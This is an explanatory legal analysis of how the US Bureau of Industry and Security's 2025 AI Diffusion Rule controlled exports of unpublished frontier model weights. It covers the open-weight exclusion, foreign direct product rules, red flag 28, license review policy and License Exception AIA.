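What the benchmarks test is probably the more serious issue. BIS worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks, but widely used benchmarks mostly test general ability, such as mathematics and programming. BIS justified Note 2 by arguing that a malicious actor would have "no incentive" to divert a closed model when a more powerful one was free. That holds if the open model is better at everything the actor wants to do. But a closed model with a lower overall score could be much better at a particular task, such as planning laboratory work, which would give a thief good reason to want it.

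### How an exporter could get an answer

BIS gave exporters two ways to establish that Note 2 excluded a model.

The first was self-classification, in which the exporter decides for itself and bears the risk of being wrong. For this exclusion, BIS wanted the exporter to rely on guidance from BIS or on a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's body for testing advanced models. A company's own estimate of B was apparently not enough. The rule gave no value for B and no list of benchmarks, and BIS left open whether any opinion would appear, with the phrase "should such opinions have been published." Under the note's terms, an exporter could not self-classify without such guidance or an opinion.

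The Commerce Department renamed the Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Note 2 kept the old name, so an exporter would have had to assume that an opinion from the renamed body counted.

The second way was a formal classification request. BIS added paragraph (f) to section 748.3 for this purpose, and the Bureau of Industry and Security still had the paragraph on its website in July 2026. The general procedure in that section would have worked like this for a model:

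1. The developer files through SNAP-R, BIS's online application system, and attaches technical documents detailed enough for BIS to classify the weights.
2. It recommends a classification and explains the technical basis. If it cannot recommend one, it describes the ambiguity that stopped it.
3. BIS replies with the correct ECCN, or with EAR99 if no entry describes the item, and assigns the decision a tracking number.

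The developer could document its own count from its training records. For B, it would have had to name the best published model, justify a set of benchmarks and estimate the cost of matching that model. It would have been proposing the standard as well as applying it, and BIS was in a better position to set the standard once for everyone.

A classification request could cover at most six items, unless BIS made an exception for related ones. Without an exception, a company with fifty fine-tuned versions of the example model would have needed nine requests. A classification does not establish whether an item is subject to the EAR, and it does not authorize a shipment. The developer could ask for an advisory opinion on a particular customer or destination, but a favorable opinion would not have bound BIS to issue a license.

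### Why BIS left open weights alone

BIS gave factual reasons for excluding open weights from the control in January 2025, and then weighed the benefits against the drawbacks. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because they were trained with less computing power and partly because developers of closed models had better algorithms that they kept secret.

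BIS said that open weights benefit people who could not easily negotiate access with a leading laboratory. Small research groups use them to study the safety of models and to develop defenses against cyberattacks. Small companies use them to build products that need expertise the large developers lack. BIS gave the example of translation, writing that small firms had built many of the leading applications on open models. Governments and independent researchers can also examine an open model's risks directly. Only the developer, thieves, and partners who negotiate access can obtain the weights of a closed model.

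BIS presented this as a judgment about present conditions. It cited a July 2024 report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, and repeated that the government would keep monitoring the risks and consider action if they grew.

Note 2 also had an economic reason. Requiring licenses for closed models no better than open ones would have burdened their developers without keeping anything from an adversary.

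### Open models in late 2026

AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The size of the gap depends on the measure and the date. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from April 2026, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, which suggests a lag of roughly eight months that spring.

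If BIS had applied the test it described in the preamble, a three-month gap between closed and open models would have left 4E091 covering only a few models at the frontier. A closed model released in September would have left the control around December, when an open one matched it. Foreign laboratories would largely have determined how quickly this happened, because a Chinese company that published a stronger model would have freed every weaker American one from the license requirement.

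Under the wording of Note 2, the result could have been almost the opposite. Suppose that three months after the example model's release, a laboratory publishes a model that is just as good. If matching the published model takes 4 × 10^26 operations with published methods, B rises to that number and the example model is no longer controlled. If it takes 5 × 10^25, B stays below 10^26, T does not change, and the example model still needs a license even though an equivalent is free online.

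Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the second outcome was a real possibility. By those estimates, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations but outscored Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which probably took more than 10^26. If DeepSeek's published methods were enough to reproduce the result, B for a model at that level was below 10^26. Under the narrow reading of the rule against lowering B, 4E091 would still have covered the two older models. The broad reading, which measures new models by old methods, might have released them, but only if someone could work out how many operations it would have taken to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro in early 2025.

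Even if progress in open models did not make the list of controlled models much shorter, it would have made the control less effective, because anyone refused a license could wait a few months and download a comparable model. The wait might have been longer for models that laboratories had finished training but not released. Raschka compared public models, while 4E091 applied to unpublished weights whether or not customers could use the models.

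## Weights trained abroad or on rented computers

Weights on a server in California were subject to the EAR because they were in the United States. A laboratory in Paris or Abu Dhabi could train a model above the threshold without its weights entering the United States, so BIS needed another legal basis to control them. It used a foreign direct product rule. These rules, in section 734.9 of the EAR, make some foreign-made items subject to US export law because US technology helped produce them.

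### How foreign direct product rules work

BIS already had a rule of this type for AI chips, section 734.9(h). A chip made in Taiwan to a Californian design is a foreign product, but it falls under the EAR if either the chip or the factory's essential equipment is the direct product of certain US technology or software. Advanced chip factories rely heavily on US design software and manufacturing tools, so their chips usually qualify.

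These rules generally cover an item only if it meets both a product scope, which describes the item and how it was made, and a destination scope, which describes where it is going. In the 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened the destination scope for chips from certain country groups to the whole world. This change also affected model weights, because BIS based the new rule for weights on the one for chips.

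### Section 734.9(l), step by step

Weights made abroad were subject to the EAR under section 734.9(l) if they met four conditions.

1. 4E091 covered the weights. The developer counted operations and applied the exclusions just as an American developer would.
2. A plant outside the United States, or a "major component" of one, produced the weights.
3. That plant or component was itself subject to the EAR and fell under one of nine entries for advanced chips, servers and related equipment.
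4. The weights were destined for any location worldwide.

Together, the two rules could bring weights under the EAR even if the weights contained nothing American. One rule covered chips made with US technology, and the other covered the weights of models trained on those chips.

The terms "plant" and "component" come from manufacturing and are not easy to apply to model weights. The EAR treat equipment as a major component of a plant if it is essential to producing the item. In a data center that trains models, the chips and servers do the arithmetic that sets the weights, so BIS considered them major components. A building of ordinary office computers would not have counted, because the nine entries cover only high-performance equipment.

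The upper tier of 3A090, the main chip entry, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density is high enough. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. The other seven entries are ".z" paragraphs, which cover equipment that BIS already lists elsewhere for other reasons, such as its encryption, but that also reaches these performance levels.

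BIS set no minimum share of training that had to run on covered chips for the rule to apply. If a laboratory did most of its pre-training on uncovered hardware and finished on covered chips, the rule probably applied, because the covered chips produced the final weights and 4E091 counted the operations from both stages. The laboratory could still have argued that a few covered servers in a large cluster were not essential.

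### Later training on other hardware

BIS did address the opposite order, in which a laboratory trains a model on covered chips and then modifies it on a machine outside the nine entries. A note to section 734.9(l) includes weights that someone had "further trained or modified" after the original training, and BIS explained in the preamble that using other hardware for the later work would not affect whether the weights were subject to the EAR. Without the note, a laboratory might have claimed that an hour of fine-tuning on such a machine produced a new item made by different equipment, since fine-tuning changes the weights and quantization can change every number in the file.

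Distillation could have brought even a small foreign model under the controls. For example, a Polish startup might have bought text from an American company's API and used it to train a small model on its own covered chips. If the text came from the unpublished example model and accounted for more than ten percent of the startup's training, the counting rules would have put the small model over the threshold. Unless either exclusion applied, the small model would have been a 4E091 item subject to the EAR.

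### Why the rule covered every destination

The Bureau of Industry and Security often limits foreign direct product rules to particular countries or companies. In December 2024, for example, it created new ones to hamper advanced chip production "by certain destinations or entities of concern." Section 734.9(l) had no such limit. Weights met its destination condition whether they were bound for Canada, bound for China, or staying in the country where a laboratory had trained them.

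BIS reasoned that a set of weights was equally dangerous wherever it was trained. It had found that many foreign organizations training or planning to train advanced models used chips made directly with US technology, and it did not want that technology to contribute to models that reached malicious actors. It also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. Under a rule limited to China, a laboratory could have lawfully sent its weights to a company in a third country, and BIS could not have examined that company before it passed the weights on.

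This also affected American developers, since BIS expected that some of them would need to build large clusters abroad. Without section 734.9(l), a US company that trained a model in Norway could have argued that the weights were Norwegian in origin and outside the EAR. The section ruled out that argument for any model that 4E091 covered.

### Jurisdiction and licensing

The EAR could apply to a model without its developer needing a license. BIS wrote that a license was "not necessarily required" just because the new rule gave the agency jurisdiction over a model.

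A foreign laboratory that kept its weights on its own servers and sold access through an API could have had a model subject to the EAR for years without making a transfer that needed a license. BIS also put a wrong cross-reference in section 734.9(l), which directed readers to the review policy for chips in section 742.6(b)(10) instead of the one for weights in section 742.6(b)(14).

Unpublished weights that 4E091 did not cover were still subject to the EAR if they were American, but generally not if they were foreign, because section 734.9(l) applied only to 4E091 items. If a better open model had raised number (B) in Note 2 above the number of operations used to train a foreign model, the foreign model would normally no longer have been subject to the EAR, including part 744's restrictions on uses such as weapons programs.

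### Three foreign laboratories

Suppose three laboratories each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on US-designed chips made in Taiwan. None publishes its weights, and B is below 10^26, so 4E091 covers all three models.

The French laboratory trains in its own data center near Paris. The chips are in entry 3A090 and the servers in 4A090, so the remaining question is whether this equipment is subject to the EAR. Before 2025, a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a French company might not have been subject to the EAR, because the chip rule's destination scope did not include France. Once BIS made that scope worldwide, the chip fell under the EAR and so did the weights. France's status as a listed country made no difference at this stage. The new wording made no exception for chips delivered before the change, though the laboratory could perhaps have argued that they stayed outside the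 EAR.

The Gulf laboratory trains in the United Arab Emirates, then quantizes the weights on ordinary processors. BIS had extended its chip controls to the Emirates in October 2023, so the laboratory's chips were subject to the EAR even before the 2025 rule. The weights were subject to the EAR too, and quantizing them on other hardware did not change that.

The Chinese laboratory uses two clusters, one in China and one rented in Malaysia, and the EAR applied to weights from either. The test depended on the type of equipment and whether it was subject to the EAR, regardless of whether the owner had bought the chips before the 2022 controls, obtained a license for them or smuggled them. Even a Chinese-designed chip could have met the test if its maker had used the relevant US technology or software, although the laboratory might have found that hard to establish.

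A few changes to the French case would have altered the answer or the reason for it:

| Change | Were the weights subject to the EAR? |
|---|---|
| The laboratory publishes the weights | No, published technology is outside the EAR |
| It uses 9 × 10^25 operations | Not under section 734.9(l), because 4E091 does not cover the model |
| It trains only on chips that are not subject to the EAR | Not under section 734.9(l) |
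| It rents a cluster in Virginia | Yes, because the weights are in the United States |

### Red flag 28

The Virginia case raises a different problem because a company that trains a model on rented computers in the United States can obtain the weights without importing any chips. Renting out raw computing power is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer usually runs its own software on the provider's machines and copies out the results.

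BIS publishes a list of "red flags," circumstances that should make an exporter ask questions before going ahead. A red flag does not prohibit a transaction. But under the EAR, "knowledge" of a violation includes awareness that one is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded the facts. BIS could therefore conclude that a company knew of a violation if it had seen a red flag and asked nothing.

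The 2025 rule added red flag 28. It applied to anyone who provided IaaS or other computing services to help train a 4E091 model for a customer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the listed countries. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for any required license or tell the customer of its duty to get one before the export.

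BIS was particularly concerned about US subsidiaries of foreign companies. If a cloud provider in Texas trains a model for the Delaware subsidiary of a company based in Singapore, which was not a listed country, handing over the weights is normally not an export, because they pass between two US companies inside the United States. An export occurs if the subsidiary later sends a copy to its parent. BIS thought there was a substantial risk of this and warned that, if the subsidiary did so without a license, the provider might have aided and abetted the violation.

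Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) describes the red flag in terms of these subsidiaries, as BIS did in the preamble. But the text BIS added to the regulations also covered customers based abroad and did not specify where the provider or its computers had to be.

The provider's first difficulty was to tell whether the customer was training a controlled model. Suppose the Singaporean company's subsidiary reserves 50,000 chips for 120 days. If each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, the maximum is:

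50,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 120 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10^26

The provider could work this out from its own billing records and see that the customer might cross the threshold. But it would have had to ask whether the customer had trained one large model or ten smaller ones, planned to publish the weights, or had done part of the training elsewhere, and often it would have had to rely on the answer. A customer that split its training among three providers might not have looked suspicious to any of them.

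### What chip buyers had to promise

BIS placed a firmer restriction on companies that received chips under License Exception AIA. Before the first shipment, the exporter had to obtain a signed certification from the "ultimate consignee," meaning the company that would own the chips. One certification per owner was enough. The owner agreed, among other things, to get BIS's permission before renting out the chips' computing power to train 4E091 models for any customer whose headquarters, ultimate parent or location was outside the listed countries. It also agreed not to pass the chips to such companies.

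The exporter had to send the certification to BIS only if the owner was receiving chips with a cumulative TPP of 253 million. The White House estimated that this equals about 16,000 advanced chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, those chips would need about six months to perform 10^26 operations, so BIS was collecting certifications from owners who could plausibly train a controlled model.

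The preamble and the certification differed on what the owner promised. In the preamble, BIS described a promise not to rent out access "sufficient to train" a 4E091 model. The certification covered access "for training" one. A Brazilian bank that rented 20,000 chips in Germany for a year to run an existing model would have had enough computing power to train a controlled model, but would not have been training one. The certification's wording, which was in the regulation itself, allowed this rental.

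The certification also went further than red flag 28. A French company's office in Dubai did not trigger the red flag, because the company's headquarters were in a listed country, but a German data center that had signed the certification could not rent chips to that office to train a controlled model. An American provider that had bought its chips in the United States apparently had no certification to sign, since a domestic sale is not an export. That provider could have trained a controlled model for a Saudi company after making the inquiries in red flag 28, while a German competitor with the same chips would have needed BIS's permission.

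Neither measure stopped customers from renting chips for other purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed rentals more directly in its 2026 rule, with a license requirement aimed at overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed destinations.

### Objections to the rule's reach

Industry criticism focused mostly on the chip controls and on the 2025 rule as a whole. Morrison Foerster reported that chip and AI executives expected the rule to stifle development and that European Union officials feared losing access to chips. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* was sarcastic about the foreign direct product rule for weights: "And why not have yet another one?"

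The obvious complaint about section 734.9(l) is that a seller of tools does not usually control what the buyer makes with them. The French laboratory might have used its own staff, data and algorithms, yet it would have needed to consult US regulations before sending its model to another company in France. BIS answered that the chips were critical to producing the weights and that nobody could train a model above the threshold without advanced computing equipment. This explains why BIS had leverage, but only while foreign laboratories needed chips made with US technology. The rule also gave laboratories that objected to US jurisdiction over their models a new reason to look for other chips.

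The rule was also hard to enforce. BIS could penalize a company that depended on American suppliers or had assets in the United States, but it had little power over a laboratory in China that kept its weights there and never disclosed how it trained them. The rule was therefore likely to burden mainly companies that were already inclined to comply. Without section 734.9(l), however, BIS would have restricted American weights but not equally capable foreign ones, even when both had been trained on the same chips.

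The main burden on cloud companies was investigating their customers. They had to trace a customer's ultimate parent company and learn enough about the customer's training runs to recognize a controlled model, and Morrison Foerster noted that BIS expected them to exercise additional diligence. BIS estimated that the whole 2025 rule would add 800 submissions, but that figure did not measure the work of questioning customers. BIS defended the rule as narrow, saying it covered only the most advanced models and left most AI trade alone, and delayed compliance until May 15, 2025 so that companies could prepare and comment.

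In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic," according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The law firm O'Melveny reported that BIS also cited industry concerns about innovation, access to foreign markets and relations with countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. These criticisms applied to the whole rule and did not address whether a simpler control should cover weights trained abroad.

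## Which transfers needed a license and how applications would be judged

If 4E091 covered a set of weights and US law applied to them, nearly every transfer of a copy needed a license. BIS's likely decision depended mostly on where the recipient, or the company that ultimately owned it, had its headquarters. BIS planned to presume denial for most of the world, but it described that policy inconsistently in different parts of the 2025 rule.

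### The worldwide license requirement

Under section 742.6(a)(13), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license for every export, reexport and in-country transfer of these weights "to all destinations worldwide." This was a regional stability control, the main control on 4E091. Exporters normally check an item's reason for control against the Country Chart, a BIS table of the destinations that need a license, but they did not need the chart for this control. The requirement included Canada, which BIS exempts from many of its other regional stability controls.

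BIS required a license for every destination, including its closest allies, and then offered an exception. It could have left those allies out, but a transfer that needs no license carries no conditions, and BIS wanted to attach security conditions even where it thought the risk was low.

BIS also controlled 4E091 for anti-terrorism reasons, which created a separate license requirement for Iran, Syria and North Korea. This changed little for ordinary shipments, since section 742.6(a)(13) already covered those countries, but it could have mattered more for foreign employees.

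### Which acts needed a license

Suppose the US developer of the example model deals with a bank in Brazil and a partner company in Germany. Leaving aside the license exception, the requirement would have applied as follows.

| Act | License needed under 4E091? |
|---|---|
| The developer copies the weights to its own server in Ireland | Yes, this is an export |
| It later copies them from Ireland to Japan | Yes, this is a reexport |
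| The German partner hands its copy to another German company | Yes, this is an in-country transfer |
| The developer installs the model on the bank's own computers in Brazil | Yes, this is an export |
| The bank uses the model through an API, from servers in Virginia | No |
| The developer fine-tunes the model on the bank's data and keeps the new weights in Virginia | No |
| It sends the bank the fine-tuned weights | Yes, this is an export |

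The API cases needed no license because only the model's output left the country. BIS imposed no new restrictions on such access, although older rules such as embargoes still applied. If the developer served Brazilian customers from its Irish server instead, it needed authorization for the copy in Ireland but not for each customer.

Under the EAR, moving weights within a country counted as an in-country transfer only if the end user or end use changed. A French laboratory that moved its weights from its own data center in Paris to its own data center in Lyon, for the same use, therefore made no transfer.

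Encryption could remove the need for a license in limited cases. Section 734.18 of the EAR, which predates the 2025 rule, excludes some transfers of end-to-end encrypted technology from its definition of exports, provided nobody intentionally stores the file in Russia or an arms-embargoed destination. A developer could perhaps have kept an encrypted backup in Ireland on that basis, but it would have had to decrypt the weights to run the model there.

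### Foreign employees

Under the deemed export rule, a laboratory in San Francisco would have needed a license for each engineer on a work visa who could open the weights file. BIS avoided this by exempting "permanent regular employees" of companies with their own or their ultimate parent's headquarters in a listed country. The exemption covered deemed exports in the United States and deemed reexports abroad, so a laboratory in Paris could also give a Brazilian employee access without a license.

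BIS took the definition of these employees from section 734.20 of the EAR. The definition covers people in permanent jobs, meaning those lasting at least a year, and long-term contractors who work full time and exclusively for the company under its direction. In the preamble, BIS described the exemption more loosely, as covering "persons employed by" such companies, but the narrower definition was the law. A summer intern or a visiting professor therefore did not qualify.

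The exemption applied regardless of nationality. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a Californian laboratory could work with the weights without a regional stability license, while a Polish hospital needed one to receive a copy. This has some logic, because the laboratory keeps the file on its own machines, while the hospital would have had its own copy. But BIS attached no security conditions to the exemption, and an employee with access is one of the more obvious routes for theft.

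The exemption had two limits. It applied only to deemed exports, so if the same engineer downloaded the weights at the company's office in Bangalore, the company had made an actual export to India. It also lifted only the requirement in section 742.6(a)(13). The anti-terrorism control comes from other sections, so the company apparently still needed a license before it gave an Iranian citizen access.

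### Who faced a presumption of denial

Section 742.6(b)(14) set a presumption of denial for applications involving any end user whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were outside 19 listed countries. BIS would refuse such an application unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. The listed countries were the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and twelve in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland.

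For advanced chips, BIS applied a presumption of denial only to arms-embargoed destinations, Macau and companies based in those places, at least until a country had used up its quota. For weights, it applied that presumption to everyone not on the list, so a company from Switzerland, Israel, India or Poland was formally in the same position as one from China.

In practice, a Swiss hospital probably had a better chance of getting a license than a Chinese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security intended to consider the destination's sensitivity, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient accepted. The hospital could have pointed to its location and its security measures, but the company would have had very little to argue about its location.

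But BIS did not explain how much security was enough to overcome the presumption. It required chip exporters to attach a purchase order and state the shipment's total TPP, but set no comparable requirements for weights. A sensible applicant would have documented who could access the file and how the data center was protected, perhaps using the security guidelines BIS wrote for Data Center VEUs, without knowing whether this would satisfy the reviewers.

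The section's wording was also awkward for companies with a foreign parent. The presumption applied if either the end user or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed countries, so it covered a German company with a Saudi parent. Read literally, it also covered a German company's subsidiary if that subsidiary was headquartered in Riyadh. The employee exemption, however, required only one of the two headquarters to be in a listed country, so the Saudi-owned German company qualified. BIS would have presumed that this company should not receive the weights, but would have let its foreign engineers work with them once it had them.

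### Four descriptions of one policy

BIS described the review policy differently in the preamble and in the regulation, and the differences could have changed the outcome of an application.

1. In one passage of the preamble, BIS applied the presumption of denial to "every license application" for these weights. It cited section 742.6(a)(12) for this, although the policy is in (b)(14).
2. On the next page, it applied the presumption to all destinations except the listed ones, and promised a presumption of approval for those.
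3. In section 742.6(b)(14), it applied the presumption according to headquarters and wrote nothing about approval.
4. In section 734.9(l), on weights made abroad, it referred readers to the review policy for chips.

The cross-reference in section 734.9(l) was wrong. It pointed to the chip policy, which did not cover 4E091, so an exporter who followed it would have found no policy to apply.

The second and third differ in substance. This table compares them and shows whether License Exception AIA could have made an application unnecessary. In the first column, "listed" means the company and its ultimate parent were both based in listed countries, and "not listed" means neither was.

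| Company's base | Where it would keep the weights | Exception possible? | Presumption in section 742.6(b)(14) | Presumption by destination, from the preamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | Listed country | Yes | None stated | Approval |
| Listed | Most other countries | Yes | None stated | Denial |
| Listed | Arms-embargoed destination or Macau | No | None stated | Denial |
| Not listed | Listed country | No | Denial | Approval |
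| Not listed | Anywhere else | No | Denial | Denial |

The regulation outranks the preamble, so a Polish company that wanted to keep weights in Germany should have expected a presumption of denial. For companies from listed countries, the regulation contained no presumption of approval or denial. In their case, the promise of approval for listed destinations is a better guide to what BIS meant than the "every license application" passage, because it is more specific and because BIS is unlikely to have presumed denial for the same recipients it was offering a license exception.

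Law firms gave their clients different summaries of the license review policy. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* ties the presumption of denial to the location of an entity's headquarters and ultimate parent, as the regulation does. Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing* describes a presumption of approval for 19 named destinations and of denial for all others. ArentFox Schiff's alert reported a presumption of approval for the listed countries and for entities based there or with a parent based there, but the copy in the National Law Review mentions only the countries.

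Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) gives the least precise summary. It describes chips and weights together and reports a presumption of approval for many countries up to a cap. That was true of chips, but BIS set no cap for weights, and a client in Brazil that relied on this summary would have been badly misled about its chances of approval to export weights there.

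Based on Perkins Coie's account of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Polish company planning a data center in Germany would have expected BIS to refuse its license application, but based on Wiley's, it would have expected approval. BIS never settled which account was correct. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

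### A French company's servers in China

The hardest case is a company from a listed country that wants to keep weights in a country under an arms embargo. Suppose a French carmaker has lawfully obtained the example model's weights and wants to run them on its own servers at a factory in Shanghai.

The copy to Shanghai needs a license, like any other, and the carmaker has to apply for one because BIS barred License Exception AIA for weights in China, whoever owned them. Section 742.6(b)(14) sets no presumption of denial for the carmaker, because its headquarters and ultimate parent are in France. The carmaker would even have had a presumption of approval according to ArentFox Schiff's summary, but both passages in the preamble point to denial.

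The chip policy does not settle the matter by analogy, because its own presumptions conflict in this case. BIS presumed denial for chips going to China and approval for chips going to companies based in listed countries, and the carmaker's factory fits both descriptions.

BIS would very probably have refused. It had built the control around the physical location of weights, and barring the exception for China but then granting licenses there freely would have made little sense. It could also have refused without a presumption, by finding on the facts that the risk of diversion was too high. The gap in the wording would have given the carmaker's lawyers perhaps little more than an argument about where the burden lay.

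The answer might have been different if the carmaker had rented space from a Chinese data center operator. BIS could have treated the operator as an end user because it would have had custody of the file, and the location of the operator's headquarters would then have triggered the presumption. An American company renting from the same operator would have faced the same uncertainty.

### Why BIS started from refusal

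The Bureau of Industry and Security based the presumption of denial on the lasting damage that one diversion could do and on how easily weights can be copied. It concluded that it had to check every recipient for diversion risk and adequate security, and that the presumption would ensure "this consistent level of scrutiny."

The last step is the weakest. BIS can scrutinize every application under a neutral, case-by-case policy, as it does for many other items. A presumption of denial adds a rule that the applicant loses in doubtful cases. That rule is defensible if a wrong approval does permanent harm and a wrong refusal only loses a sale, and BIS could have made that argument. The argument would have been weaker for a hospital in Zurich than for a trading company with unknown owners, but the presumption treated the two alike.

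BIS was more lenient with chips. For countries that were neither listed nor arms-embargoed, it presumed approval until a country had received 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, after which it planned to refuse applications. That is 50,000 chips at about 15,800 TPP each, the figure implied by the White House's estimates. A government that gave the United States suitable assurances could have had its quota doubled. Weights had no quota within which approval was presumed, and assurances brought no benefit.

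The difference is partly justified. BIS could set a chip quota below what it thought a frontier model would need, so a country could get useful computing power without the most dangerous capability. A quota could not limit weights in this way, because one copy has all of the model's abilities and its holder can make more.

The two policies still fit together badly. If each of those 50,000 chips completed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, one country's quota could reach the threshold quite quickly:

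10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days

A Brazilian company with access to all of Brazil's quota could therefore have trained the kind of model that BIS presumed Brazilians should not receive. This is partly explained by BIS's expectation that the frontier would move well beyond that level by 2027, but the 10^26 threshold would have risen only if published models improved enough to raise it under Note 2. Unless an exclusion applied, the company would have needed a license, subject to a presumption of denial, to give its own model to another company in Brazil.

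The gap between the two policies widened in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. From then until 4E091 was removed later that year, applications to export those chips to China formally faced a more favorable review policy than applications to export weights to Poland.

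### Objections to the country list

The list included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and 13 of NATO's 32. Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states were not on it. Because the test was where a company had its headquarters, a French company could have kept weights in Warsaw under the license exception, while a Polish company faced a presumption of denial even if it kept them in Paris. Treating companies differently according to their home member state is hard to reconcile with a single European market.

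Governments objected mainly to the chip quotas, which used the same list. On the day the rule appeared, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern that it restricted some member states and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk.

BIS justified the list with two criteria but did not explain how any country had met or failed them. The first was that the government had taken measures to prevent diversion. The preamble gave two versions of the second. For chips, it was an environment in which companies would use advanced AI to advance the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. For weights, it was an environment that would encourage uses with significant economic benefits. Poland might reasonably have claimed to meet either version. The rule let governments seek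 a larger chip quota by giving assurances, but it described no comparable way to join the list.

The excluded countries arguably lost less than the list suggests. Their companies could use any American model through an API. If data had to stay in the country, a cloud company from a listed country could host the weights there under the exception, as long as the host country was not under an arms embargo and the facility was secure enough. But a Polish bank or ministry could not easily get its own copy of the weights.

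Some customers want their own copy of the weights. An organization that depends on a foreign provider's servers cannot run the model on an isolated network, and the provider can raise the price, change the model or end the service. American developers would have lost this part of the market as well, because a customer whose application failed could have downloaded an open-weight model and accepted somewhat lower performance.

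Supporters of tighter controls also commented on the Bureau of Industry and Security rule. Its docket, BIS-2025-0001, had 67 comments by May 16, 2025, the day after the comment period closed, according to the Federal Register. One of them, *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), urged the government to secure important models stored abroad, because stolen weights could be a "compute shortcut" for an adversary.

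IAPS argued that China was short of computing power, citing Epoch AI's finding that only three of the 29 known models trained at GPT-4's scale by January 2025 were Chinese. A rival short of computing power has the most to gain from stealing weights. This is a good argument for protecting weights abroad, but it supports security conditions more directly than it supports a list of favored countries, because thieves can also break into a badly protected server in a listed country.

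IAPS also wanted importing countries, including allies, to uphold US export controls or face strict limits on their imports. A country's treatment would then have depended on its enforcement record, which Poland could improve, and listed countries that BIS had treated as safe would also have faced pressure. IAPS acknowledged that overly broad or complex rules could hamper legitimate trade and strain relations with partners.

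BIS itself accepted the diplomatic objection when it announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to a second tier. For chips, the 2026 rule instead names the destinations that need a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS restored its earlier country-based requirements and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of diversion risks. Headquarters still matter, because qualifying recipients based in the United States or with a US parent do not need a license for those five countries, subject to reporting by the exporter.

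## Transfers without a license: License Exception AIA and data center security

A company's one alternative to applying for a license was License Exception AIA, in section 740.27 of the EAR. It allowed the company to send 4E091 weights to a recipient based in a listed country if the recipient kept them in a secure enough data center. Under the exception, a Californian developer could have put the example model on its own servers in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company with an equally secure data center could not have received it.

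### What section 740.27 required

Paragraph (a)(3) of section 740.27 set three conditions for weights.

1. The recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in a listed country.
2. The recipient was located outside Macau and the arms-embargoed destinations.
3. The weights would be in a facility that met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of BIS's security guidelines for trusted data centers, which are in supplement no. 10 to part 748.

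The "or" in the headquarters condition may have been a mistake. Under the regulation, a company qualified if either it or its parent was headquartered in a listed country, so a German company with a Saudi parent qualified. But in the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ruled out any company if either headquarters was outside the listed countries. That would exclude the German company and also an American developer's subsidiary with its own headquarters in Kuala Lumpur, although BIS wanted American developers to be able to store models abroad. Both companies could have relied on the regulation. The result was odd for the German company, because nobody needed a license to send it weights, but BIS would have presumed denial if anyone had applied for one.

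The location condition referred to the recipient, not the server. Read literally, it did not cover the case of a company renting server space in a country where it had no office, so a sensible exporter would have checked the locations of both the recipient and the server.

The storage condition covered where the weights "will be stored," so the exporter had to find out about the recipient's data center before sending anything. Moving the weights to another country later required separate authorization.

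BIS required much less paperwork for weights than for chips. A chip exporter had to collect the buyer's signed certification, tell the buyer how BIS classified the items, and give written notice that each shipment used the exception. Section 740.27 applied these duties to chips and their software and technology but not to weights, although BIS described the duty to pass on the classification as covering 4E091 too in the preamble. An exporter of weights had to keep records that BIS could inspect, but the section did not require it to tell BIS that a copy had gone to Malaysia.

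### Storage inside the listed countries

Suppose the developer sends the example model to a hospital in Munich, which will run it on its own server. The hospital and the server are both in a listed country. It is hard to tell whether the server room had to meet the requirements in the three security paragraphs.

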